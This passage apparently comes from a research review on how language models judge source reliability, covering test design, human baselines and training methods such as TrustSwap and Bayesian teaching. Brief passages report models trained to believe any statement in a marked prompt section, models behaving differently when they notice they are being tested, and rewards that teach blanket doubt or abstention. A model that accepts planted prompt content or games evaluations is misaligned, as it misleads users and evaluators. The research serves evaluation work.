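When p is 0.7, a red chip the model sees itself has a ratio of 2.3. A report of "red" has a ratio of 1.6 if it comes from someone who is right 80% of the time, and 1, the same as no report, if it comes from someone who is right half the time.

The reporters were right 80% of the time, but the prompt didn't give this figure, so the model had to estimate q from a short description of the reporter. Only the description changed; the urns, chips and reports stayed the same. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna put q at exactly one half for 46% of the reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Among the rest, its estimates were slightly higher for the Black reporters (0.85 against 0.81). A tester who discarded the one-half answers as refusals would have missed the main effect and reported a small one in the opposite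 direction. Answering one half isn't wrong, since the model had no record of the reporter's accuracy, but changing the description shouldn't make that answer five times as common.

Generated evidence can't show whether a model would do as well with real documents. Matched pairs come closer, because most of each item is real. The tester doesn't need the item's whole history, since any difference between the answers to the two versions must come from the edit or from chance. Ahdritz and Kleiman tried both methods. When a reliable and an unreliable source disagreed, GPT-4o failed to give the reliable source's figure 20.3% of the time with invented documents and 28.8% with edited news articles. Llama 3.3 70B failed 32.3% and 43.1% of the time. They suggest that real articles from good and bad sites resemble each other more than an imitation encyclopedia resembles an imitation forum post, so the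 invented documents may have made the task too easy.

Matched pairs show that an answer changed, but seldom how much it should have changed. An edit can also leave a trace, such as a sentence that doesn't fit its paragraph.

When a test uses evidence whose history came out later, both the evidence and the history are real. Courts, auditors and regulators can demand records that readers never see, and archives sometimes open. The ruling on the Colgate poster, for example, made public how the interviewers had questioned the dentists. But these cases are a selected sample, because they include only the deceptions that somebody caught. Undiscovered deceptions remain among the supposedly sound items. The famous cases are also in the models' training data.

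A test of this skill can easily measure the wrong thing. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models, which couldn't search the web, said yes for only 12% to 18%. They often justified a "no" by noting that the text didn't mention a retraction. The question tests whether a model remembers news of the retraction. Reasoning about the abstract may not help, because the evidence of a problem is often in laboratory records.

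A better version of the test would use articles whose problems came to light after the model's training data ended. The tester would give the model what a careful reader could have known at the time and ask for the probability that the article had a serious problem. Even then, a low score could mean that the clues weren't there, so the tester would need to show that some human readers had found them.

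### Rules for designing a test

A test should use separate conversations to measure whether a model recognizes that a source is unreliable and whether it uses that judgment when answering. If the model has just rated a source as unreliable, seeing that rating in the prompt may make it more cautious on the main question than it would otherwise have been. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that asking for a rating first roughly tripled the weak correlation between a site's reliability and its influence. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by sending 48 independent requests for each scenario, so the model never made a final choice after answering questions about the sources.

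A tester should also change one feature at a time. If the paid review is longer than the unpaid one, nobody can tell whether the payment or the length made the difference. Testers need to run each pair of reports in both orders, because swapping the order shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 percentage points, though it had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to the prompt, matching the length of their real interventions, Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to order fell from 41.8 points to 16.0. Anyone testing a warning should therefore compare it with filler of the same length and not only with the bare prompt.

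The test should include sound items and penalize models for doubting them. In a follow-up test, Thelwall asked the same three models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. Google's Gemma 3 27B flagged about 97% or more of the articles in each of eight journals. A manual check of 30 articles found only two plausible problems, and Thelwall couldn't be sure of either. Gemma would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of flawed articles. Giving credit only when the model names the specific flaw, as Pradhan and Goley did with impossible statistics, also exposes this kind of indiscriminate doubt.

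To test whether a model has learned to reason about processes in general, the tester has to hold out whole kinds of process from training, because new examples of a familiar trick show only that the model knows that trick. For instance, developers could train a model on paid reviews and hidden trial results, then test it on cropped photographs. Success varies greatly by kind. The models that nearly always caught Pradhan and Goley's impossible interval hardly ever caught the impossible p-value, so a model's average score on familiar flaws is a poor guide to how it will do on a new one.

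The material should be long and untidy, because models often fail to mention flaws in a busy chat that they would catch in a single message. Ahdritz and Kleiman made a start by placing their documents among 15 irrelevant web pages, but a real search may involve dozens of relevant ones. A prompt that sounds like an exam could also make a model unusually careful. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) recommends neutral wording, or running a test with two wordings and comparing the results.

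Finally, the items must be new to the model. Ahdritz and Kleiman say this is the main reason they released a method of generating documents and not just a fixed set, since anyone can run it again once the old documents have leaked into training data. Ashkinaze and colleagues wanted real facts, so they used obscure official statistics that a model may have read but probably hasn't memorised, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Haiti in 1984.

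### A worked test

The test below is a constructed illustration, and no one has run it on a model.

A company has a new plant food that is equally likely to work or not. It has run four garden trials. Each trial comes out favourable with probability 3/4 if the plant food works and 1/4 if it doesn't. One of four writers, all equally likely, then reports two results:

- A neutral writer draws two of the four results at random.
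- An advocate picks the two most favourable.
- A critic picks the two least favourable.
- An inventor ignores the trials and always writes that two went well.

The prompt explains all this and then gives the report: "Two gardens tried the plant food, and the tomatoes grew better in both." The model has to give the probability that the plant food works and the probability that each writer wrote the report.

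To find the exact answer, the tester calculates how likely each writer was to produce this report. The neutral writer produces it with probability (3/4)² if the plant food works and (1/4)² if it doesn't. The advocate produces it whenever at least two trials were favourable, and the critic only when all four were.

| Writer | Probability of this report if the plant food works | If it doesn't | Probability of this writer, given the report | Belief that it works, if the writer is known |
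|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.563 | 0.063 | 15% | 90% |
| Advocate | 0.949 | 0.262 | 29% | 78% |
| Critic | 0.316 | 0.004 | 8% | 99% |
| Inventor | 1 | 1 | 48% | 50% |

The second column adds up to 2.83 and the third to 1.33. Since the writers are equally likely, the probability that the plant food works is 2.83 ÷ (2.83 + 1.33), or 68%. The same method gives 50% for a report of one good and one bad result, and 15% for a report of two bad ones.

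The table compares three hypothetical models by their average Brier scores over many reports, where lower is better. The credulous model treats every report as neutral, so it answers 90%, 50% or 10% and gives the neutral writer a probability of 100%. The suspicious model always answers 50%, and it gives the neutral writer a probability of zero and each of the other three a probability of one third. The discerning model gives the exact answers.

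| Model | Whether it works, all reports | Neutral reports only | Invented reports only | Which writer, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 1.50 |
| Suspicious | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Discerning | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The discerning model scores best on the full set. But the suspicious model would have scored best if the tester had used only invented reports, and the credulous model would have scored best with only neutral ones. The discerning model does slightly worse in both cases because it can't identify the report's writer with certainty. At identifying writers, the suspicious model does worse than an uninformed guess of 25% for each, which would score 0.75.

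The gap between 0.40 and 0.45 is so small that chance can hide it. When the plant food happens to work, the credulous model's 90% looks better than the correct 68%. It would take roughly 140 reports for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Comparing the answers with the exact probabilities avoids this problem, because the credulous model's answer is 22 points too high every time it reads of two good results.

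These scores measure how well a model infers who an unknown writer is. To measure how well it uses information about the writer, the tester starts new conversations that show the same sentence and say who wrote it. The discerning model should now answer 90% for the neutral writer, 78% for the advocate, 99% for the critic and 50% for the inventor. The critic's figure is the highest because a critic who reports two good results had no bad ones to report. The credulous model stays at 90% for every writer, and the suspicious one stays at 50%. The correct size of each change is known in this test, unlike in most matched pairs made from real items.

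A harder version would replace the list of writers with clues, such as the name of a gardening magazine that carries the company's advertisements. The test would no longer have a single correct probability, because the answer would depend on how often such magazines slant their reports. But the tester would still know how each report was produced, and could score the model's answers across many reports.

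### How well people do

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) gave people a problem that also had a known process and an exact answer. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

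In one round, most participants would have seen 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. But the two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so they were 70 on average, and the best estimate was 110. The median answer was 120. It was 110 in a control group that saw 70 in place of each hidden number, so people could do the arithmetic when they saw all the numbers.

Across three versions of the experiment, 60% of participants gave answers that best fit either the exact calculation or complete neglect of the hidden numbers, so the median hides two very different groups. A model that scores at the human average may therefore resemble few actual people, and a useful baseline should report the whole distribution. A reminder about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased it, which is another reason to test models on untidy material. *Everyday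 Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong neglect of selection in a game where people learned from the results of others' investments.

In *Lateral Reading* (2017), the best-known baseline for real sources, Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. In one task, participants compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has about 64,000 members, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that had split off over adoption by same-sex couples. In another, they judged a site about the minimum wage, which turned out to be the work of a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

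| Group | Average score on the splinter group (out of 2) | On the minimum-wage site (out of 4) | Share who found the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 3.3 | 100% |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.3 | 60% |
| Students | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% |

(The last column includes people who found the firm only after the researchers told them that someone else was paying for the site.)

The fact-checkers read laterally, meaning they left an unfamiliar page almost at once and opened new tabs to see what others had written about its publisher. They left the splinter group's page after 32 seconds on average. Eight of the ten historians also left it, after 88 seconds on average, but most of the ten still judged the site by its contents. Seven took the article's references as a sign of quality. The historians' scores are surprising because source criticism is their own method. They asked sensible questions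 about the source, but most looked for the answers on its own website.

Ten people per profession is a small sample, and the fact-checkers were doing something close to their daily work. A model given only the page can't read laterally, so a fair comparison with people has to give it a search tool. A model may also remember these two organisations from its training data, so a repeat of the study would need new ones. Neither Enke nor Wineburg and McGrew asked people for probabilities about how the evidence was produced, so neither study provides a human score for a test like the plant food one.

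### Whether the tests reward the wrong thing

Generated cases can reward knowledge of the generator if the tester hides the process and leaves only clues. Suppose the program that writes the reports gives its inventors round numbers a little too often. A model could learn to distrust round numbers and score well without understanding motives or selection. The plant-food test avoids this problem because its prompt describes the whole generator, and the task is to use that description.

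Varying the generator helps. Of Zhang and colleagues' 500 scenarios, 120 vary the structure, such as the number of sources or how many people passed a report on, and another 80 use more natural prose. They acknowledge that they still wrote or controlled all of it. A stronger safeguard would be to have a separate team build a second generator and to check the results against edited real items. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's check, models that reasoned before answering did better on both invented documents and edited real items, so the invented documents alone did not produce that pattern.

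The objection seems stronger against high scores than against low ones, because an unfamiliar generator doesn't explain why a model would ignore a stated difference between a neutral writer and an inventor. But a model might score low because it notices that the case is fictional. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that this happened occasionally.

The other objection is to tests that rely on people's ratings of real sources. Someone who shares the splinter group's views on the family might say that Wineburg and McGrew's scoring rewarded people for their politics, since it gave no points to anyone who found the two organisations equally trustworthy. The minimum-wage task is less open to this objection because who paid for a website is a matter of fact, and a reader can find it out without disapproving of the funder.

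Ashkinaze and colleagues took their reliability scores from other researchers, who had combined several sets of ratings, and they defend the scores by pointing out that those sets broadly agreed. This agreement addresses concerns about the quirks of any one rater, but raters with similar politics would also agree. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found in a survey that support for the principle that models should give more weight to reliable sources was similar across political parties, but people who accept that principle can still disagree about which sources are reliable.

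Ahdritz and Kleiman make a narrower claim. They call a source trustworthy if its factual statements are consistently accurate, even if it has an ideological slant or covers events selectively. This claim is easier to defend, but it leaves out selection, one of the main ways accurate evidence misleads.

Testers can avoid the raters by inventing the sources and assigning each a record, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that no one's politics affects the record. But such a test doesn't show whether a model knows which real newspapers to trust. To test that, testers could score the models against several lists drawn up by people with different politics and report whether the ranking of the models changes.

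## How to train the skill

Developers can try to teach a model to judge sources during pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, or reinforcement learning. Most of the methods below teach the model to respond to labels that someone else has attached to sources. This helps when the labels are right, but it doesn't teach the model the harder skill of inferring from a document itself how it was produced.

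### Learning which texts to believe

Pretraining scores a model only on predicting text, but the model might still learn to believe some texts more than others, because true statements help to predict other texts. If an encyclopedia gives a chemist's year of birth, obituaries and biographies will mostly agree with it, while a forum joke about the chemist helps to predict little except other jokes. A model that stores the encyclopedia's content more firmly than the joke's will predict other texts better, provided it can tell which kind of text it is reading.

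*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings. In the first stage, they trained the model on definitions, such as that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answers said that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted the answers, so one might say that abc was Socrates when the answers said that abc lived in the UK.

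In the second stage, the model read new definitions with the same two tags, but no questions. Nothing in this stage showed which definitions to believe, yet the model's later answers agreed more often with the new definitions that had the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs. Since the tags had no meaning before the first stage, the model must have learned in that stage to absorb more from definitions with the reliable tag.

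The gap grew as the tags became better predictors of accuracy, and disappeared when they had no predictive value. When a tag correctly indicated whether a definition was true 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag, even though the accompanying questions showed which definitions were true. It relied on the source's reputation over direct evidence.

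After the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag pushed the model's parameters in a direction more like that of the matching questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' best guess is that this is why learning those definitions also improved the answers, though they don't have a full explanation. A further puzzle is that when they asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one. On that test, at least, the model seems to have learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag more than to favor those with the reliable one.

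The model may also not retain the source of what it learned. In the main version of the experiment, a probe of the model's activations could not be used to identify which tag had introduced a given string, though it could when the words of the definition came in a different order. The tag may have affected how firmly the model stored the definition and then been lost. If so, the model can't later discard everything that rests on a bad source, as a historian can after discovering that a chronicler was a forger.

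These were toy data, and ordinary signs of credibility had much less effect in a later study, *Believe It or Not* (2025), which trained models on synthetic documents designed to implant particular facts. Rewriting the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none made little difference to what the models believed, although replacing technical language with plain language reduced belief somewhat. The two results are compatible because Pythia had seen how reliable each tag was, while nothing in the synthetic documents showed that famous institutions were right more often.

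### Web addresses in pretraining

Web pages come with a natural tag, their address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or word fragments) matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

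That is a large saving, but trust may explain little of it. Replacing every address with a random string worked just as well, though this alone wouldn't rule out trust, because the tags that Pythia learned were also random strings. Short topic labels such as "technology leader biography" worked about as well too, and a topic doesn't identify who wrote the text. The benefit seems to come mostly from sorting documents into groups, though Gao and colleagues don't rule out that the model also learns which groups are useful.

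The trained model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the address of the trivia site Fact Monster came before them, compared with 53.6% for the message board 4chan and 54.7% for no address. But a model can learn to imitate how people write on 4chan without learning to discount what they claim. Addresses of nonexistent sites, such as factquizmaster.com, also helped, even though the model couldn't have learned how accurate those sites were.

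*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that URLs speed up pretraining. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens performed as well as one trained without them on 100 billion. Scores for each document's educational quality had no noticeable effect. Topic labels didn't help either, perhaps because they were broader than the ones Gao and colleagues used.

A third study, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), used artificial languages whose hidden features the researchers controlled. Models trained with labels became worse at inferring those features from a short extract. If the same holds for real text, labelling sources in pretraining could weaken a model's ability to infer where an unlabelled document came from, because a model that is always given the source doesn't need to learn to infer it.

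### Training on documents with credibility labels

After pretraining, developers can show the model examples of how to use a label. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls this credibility-aware generation.

Researchers took about 15,000 items from existing question-answering and dialogue datasets and labelled each retrieved passage as high, medium or low in credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers and had it write explanations that referred to the labels, then trained small models to produce these explanations.

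For their tests, they calculated the label from three ratings:

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T ÷ threshold⌋, 1), S)

R is the passage's relevance to the question and S is its source's reliability, both scored from 1 to 3. T is the passage's age, and the brackets round down, so a passage loses a point of relevance for each full period of age. An up-to-date fake story that answers the question directly scores 1 because its source does, and an irrelevant page from a good newspaper also scores 1. The label therefore doesn't distinguish deceptive passages from irrelevant ones. In the training data, the label reflected relevance alone, so the models learned to ignore irrelevant passages, which is always safe, but not how to handle a relevant passage from a dubious source.

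The training still helped with fake news. The test had 480 multiple-choice questions about recent events, with real stories labelled "high" and generated fakes labelled "low". Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 20.4% without the labels and 31.5% with them, while the trained Mistral model scored 61.3%. But the labels always matched the truth, so a simple program that read only the story marked "high" would have done very well. The test doesn't measure how the model handles a wrong label.

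Training also requires labels, which *CrEst* (2025) estimates automatically from how much the retrieved documents agree with one another. This saves manual labeling, but copies of one mistaken report agree perfectly, so the one reporter who checked the story and contradicts them looks unreliable.

### Why test sources should be new to the model

In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters to produce the rating itself, from 0.1 to 1. They started with more than 140,000 statements from web articles and rated each one by averaging three organisations' ratings of its source. Because most of these ratings were high, the researchers added fake articles and deliberately damaged text to fill in the lower part of the scale. Each kind of damage multiplied the rating by a fixed factor. An article rated 0.9 would drop to 0.36 if software replaced words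 with their opposites, and to 0.83 if it inserted random punctuation.

They kept every source in the test set out of the training set. Suppose a tabloid has 500 articles in the data, all rated 0.4. If 400 are in the training set and 100 are in the test set, the model can learn to recognise the tabloid's style and answer 0.4 for those 100 without assessing what they say. It would then score well on the test but poorly on newspapers it had never read.

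On new sources, the model's ratings were off by 0.09 on average and accounted for 78% of the variation in the assigned ratings. That is a good result for such a small model, but the same eight kinds of damage appeared in both training and testing, so the model could have scored well by recognizing familiar damage. Publishers seldom use damage such as random punctuation to mislead readers. Undamaged articles from the same source all had the same rating, so the model also couldn't learn to recognize a bad article from a good newspaper. On collections of claims checked by people, it beat the best alternative by three to six percentage points.

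A separate model writes TRACE's explanations after seeing the rating. When Chandra and colleagues changed the rating, for instance from 0.3 to 0.8, the explanation changed to match in 89% of cases. They present this as evidence that the two parts of the system are consistent. It also means that the explanation model will usually justify whatever rating it receives, so its explanations don't support the rating.

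### TrustSwap: labels that should not decide the verdict

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to misuse labels that rate how trustworthy a source is, even when the reward function doesn't include them. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studies this with a test called TrustSwap, which gives a model a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source and a trust label for that source. The model then gives a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), its confidence, and a decision on whether to search for more evidence.

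Their rule is that the labels should affect the model's confidence and how readily it searches, while the content of the evidence decides the verdict. Labels can be wrong or out of date, and an attacker might tamper with them. The model can already express doubt about a source through its confidence, so the labels don't need to change the verdict too.

TrustSwap swaps the high and low labels and changes nothing else. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change, among cases where the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap. In one example, a model supported a claim that the US immigration agency had removed thousands of gang members, with 95% confidence, based on two figures from the agency's website. When the labels on the two figures changed from high to low, the model's confidence fell to between 30% and 50% and it requested a search, as the rule requires. But it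 also changed its verdict to "not enough information".

The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, before and after training, and the existing fact-checker Veri-R1. Confidence and search each moved in the right direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. The verdicts also changed, and Veri-R1 had a flip rate of 20.3% in the main setting, which used 984 real-world claims and a neutral prompt. The table gives the Qwen3 models' flip rates in all six settings.

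| Claims and prompt | 4B untrained | 4B, ordinary training | 4B, swapped labels | 8B untrained | 8B, ordinary training | 8B, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world, neutral | 7.6% | 8.9% | 7.8% | 10.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| Real-world, rule stated | 19.3% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 15.8% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Scientific, neutral | 4.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Scientific, rule stated | 9.6% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 10.7% |
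| Conflicting sources, neutral | 5.9% | 4.4% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Conflicting sources, rule stated | 8.5% | 8.2% | 6.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 14.7% |

Stating the rule in the prompt usually made results worse. But the prompt also told the models to ask for more evidence instead of committing to a verdict when they had only low-trust sources, so many of the extra flips to "not enough information" were a reasonable response to mixed instructions.

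### What the training set taught

In ordinary training, the model wrote eight answers to each claim, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored above their average. The reward depended on the answer's format, whether its verdict was correct and which evidence it chose. At 8B parameters, this raised the flip rate in every setting, but accuracy in the main setting fell from 67.0% to 65.1%.

The training set may be the cause. It contained only 311 claims, and the true or undecidable ones had only high-trust sources, so every claim with a low-trust source was false. A model could therefore earn reward by treating a low-trust label as a sign of falsehood, without weighing the evidence.

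But the pattern of flips doesn't fit this explanation very well. A model that had learned "low trust means false" should switch to "refuted" when its sources lose their high labels. In the 4B model, most flips instead involved "not enough information". Nearly three quarters of those were switches to that verdict, and almost all of these switches occurred when the swap lowered trust. In the 8B model, reversals between "supported" and "refuted" fell from 4.2% to 2.6% after training, while flips involving "not enough information" rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. So the skewed training set may have contributed to the increase, but Su and colleagues haven't shown that it caused it. Training on a set without the skew would show whether it did.

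As a remedy, they used each training claim twice, once with its original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded the same verdict both times. A true claim whose sources all had high labels now also appeared with low ones, so the model could no longer infer falsehood from a low label alone. But it could still infer falsehood from a mix of labels, because a claim whose sources have both high and low labels still has both after the swap, and every such claim in the training set was false. This may be why the remedy did almost nothing for mixed evidence.

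In the 4B models, the remedy cut flips by 7% to 35% compared with ordinary training in four of the six settings, without lowering accuracy or making the models' confidence less sensitive to labels. The largest cut was on claims from a dataset that also supplied most of the training claims. In the main setting, the model trained with the remedy still flipped slightly more often than the untrained one, so the remedy mostly undid damage from the training itself. The remedy also helped when the researchers removed the labels altogether, a change the model had not been trained on. It did not reduce reversals.

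The remedy had no detectable effect at 8B in any setting. The 8B training used a learning rate a quarter as large because the larger one had made training unstable. The extra examples may therefore have had too little influence, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Directly rewarding good use of labels worked no better. One reward gave the model credit when its confidence and searches tracked the trust labels, among other things, and a variant added credit for abstaining on weak evidence. Over five random seeds, neither changed the flip rate in the main setting, although both had looked promising in single-seed trial runs.

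### Whether the rule is right

The TrustSwap rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reader should trust some sources more than others. Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time supports a claim, and an independent source that is right 60% of the time denies it. A reader who started at 50% should now think the claim is 86% likely. If the two sources' records are swapped, that figure should drop to 14%. TrustSwap would count this sensible reversal as an error. GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time Zhang and colleagues swapped two sources' records, so it would fail a test that used this rule.

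The rule makes more sense if the verdict represents what the evidence indicates and the confidence represents how far to believe that evidence. It also makes sense where attackers can change the labels. Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible and report reversals separately because a system might reasonably abstain when trust falls.

They argue that many of the reversals are indefensible under any rule, because 74% of the 4B model's reversals came from evidence with high-trust sources and no low-trust ones, and lowering trust in every high-trust source together can weaken a conclusion but not reverse it. That holds if all the sources were labeled high-trust, but some of these cases may also have included sources with medium or unknown labels. If one of those disagreed with a high-trust source, lowering trust in the high-trust source could properly reverse the verdict. A cleaner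 test would require a fixed verdict only for claims whose sources agree.

### Training on how far to change one's mind

A developer can also train a model on how much its beliefs should change, as calculated from a formula. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a simulated travel agency. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a customer and then learned which one the customer preferred. A good agent gradually works out whether the customer cares about price, duration, stops or departure time.

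The researchers compared two teachers. One always recommended the flight the customer would choose. The other, a program that applied Bayes' rule to the customer's earlier choices, was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows the models' accuracy on new sets of flights after five rounds. Guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Before training | Taught by correct answers | Taught by Bayesian guesses |
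|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian program itself scored 81%. Its wrong guesses were more useful for teaching than the right answers, probably because they were what a careful agent would conclude from the information available, while the right answers depended on preferences the model couldn't yet know. The same may apply to judging documents. If a misleading press release happens to be about a drug that works, it is better to train the model to answer with the probability that the press release justifies, because training it to answer "it works" teaches it to believe press releases.

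Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used more realistic evidence, taken from the 1674–1913 trial records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the testimony into items and rated how strongly each pointed to guilt. The trained models then read descriptions of the items, without the ratings, and stated how likely the defendant was to be guilty.

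The aim was to simulate different kinds of jurors, so the models had to follow whichever rule the prompt gave them, including biased ones. One family of rules, named after the economist David Grether, changes Bayes' rule to

belief in a claim ∝ (probability of the evidence if the claim is true)^β × (initial belief)^α

When α and β are both 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror starts at 50% and hears testimony that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty. With α at 1, the formula gives 75% if β is 1, 63% if β is 0.5, and 90% if β is 2. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the formula's result, so an answer of 60% when the formula gave 75% earned 0.85.

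This training reduced the average error by 26.5% on rules with more extreme settings than the models had practised, but the remaining errors were large. Llama 3.1 8B's average error fell from 24 percentage points to 17.5, and Mistral 7B's fell from 28 to 23. Models trained only on Grether's family also improved on other rules, though Qwen 2.5 7B gained very little.

The reward works because the formula supplies a target, so a developer who knows only whether the defendant was guilty can't use it in the same form. Suppose a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty. An answer of 100% would be 30 points from the truth on average, while the honest answer of 70% would be 42 points from it, so the reward would teach overconfidence. The Brier score avoids this problem.

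### Whether this carries over to real documents

Qiu and colleagues report that models trained on flight recommendations also improved at recommending hotels and at shopping for real products online. Cheng and colleagues used real documents, the Old Bailey transcripts, but they tested transfer only within that collection, and their targets came from another model's ratings. They also restricted training to cases with roughly independent evidence so they could calculate the targets exactly. None of these experiments shows whether the training would help a model interpret a press release or a news photograph.

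Training a model on updating rules may not help it judge evidence such as a press release. It mostly teaches the model to combine probabilities, which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could already do when the prompt stated the probabilities. The harder part of judging a press release about a drug is estimating how likely the company was to publish it if the drug worked and if it didn't. Learning from customers' flight choices may not teach this, because the customers weren't trying to mislead anyone.

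*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models accept any statement in a marked part of the prompt. The trained models believed 74% to 100% of statements from two public collections not used in training, and the habit carried over to facts rewritten as news articles and policy documents. This suggests that training on short statements can change how a model treats whole documents. However, learning to believe everything in a marked section is much easier than learning to work out why an author left something out.

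### Rewarding inference about the process

None of the training methods described above directly rewards a model for working out how an author selected facts, why they chose certain wording, or what they stood to gain. The closest methods trained detectors on altered images and Li and colleagues' model on the different impressions that a news preview and its full article give. These methods teach a model to recognise a result of the process that produced the evidence, such as a pasted region or a misleading preview, but not the rule or motive behind it.

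The plant-food test could provide a direct reward, because the tester knows who wrote each report. One possible reward is 1 − B/2, where B is the Brier score for the model's probabilities for the four writers. Over many reports, a model that calculates the probabilities exactly would average 0.68, and one that gives each writer a probability of 25% would average 0.63. This difference is small, so training would need many examples to learn from it.

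Developers would also eventually have to replace the stated rules with realistic clues, or the model would learn only to solve probability puzzles.

### How a reward for doubt can backfire

Rewarding the model only for finding flaws would be simpler, but it could easily make the model sceptical of everything. If the model gains a point for every flawed item it flags and loses nothing for flagging a sound one, its best strategy is to flag everything.

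Penalising mistakes helps only if the training set has enough sound items. Suppose each correct judgement scores a point and each wrong one loses a point. A reader who doubts 84% of flawed items and 16% of sound ones scores an average of 0.68 per item, whatever the mix. A reader who doubts everything averages zero on a balanced set, but 0.80 if 90% of the items are flawed. Doubting everything becomes the better strategy once more than 84% of the items are flawed, which could easily happen in a training set made from famous deceptions.

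Allowing the model to abstain raises a similar difficulty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and "not enough information" earns zero, then answering pays only when the model's probability of being right is above

k ÷ (1 + k)

The threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 80% when k is 4. Raising the penalty makes the model abstain more often but doesn't help it tell good evidence from bad.

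Something like this may have happened in the TrustSwap training. The 8B model's share of "not enough information" answers rose from 16% to 26%, while its accuracy fell slightly. The reward included no bonus for doubt, but Su and colleagues had resampled the training claims so that "not enough information" was the right answer 30% of the time, about twice its share in the original pool. A model can learn to give an answer more often just because that answer is right more often in training. The model seems to have become more inclined to abstain, but some of the extra abstentions were probably justified, so the figures don't prove that it abstained indiscriminately.

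In a separate experiment, the model received a reward for giving the same verdict before and after a label swap, but only if both verdicts were correct. Without that condition, it could have collected the reward by always answering "not enough information".

Training with even a proper score, such as the Brier score, teaches the model how common flaws are in its training set. Suppose 80% of the training items are flawed, and the model then reads a newspaper in which 5% of the articles are. A clue that is three times as common in flawed items should raise the probability of a flaw to 92% in training, but only to 14% in the newspaper. A model that still answers 92% will distrust many sound articles. Developers could reduce this risk by varying the share of flawed items during training and stating it in the prompt, so that the model learns to combine the clue with the stated share instead of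 memorising a fixed one.
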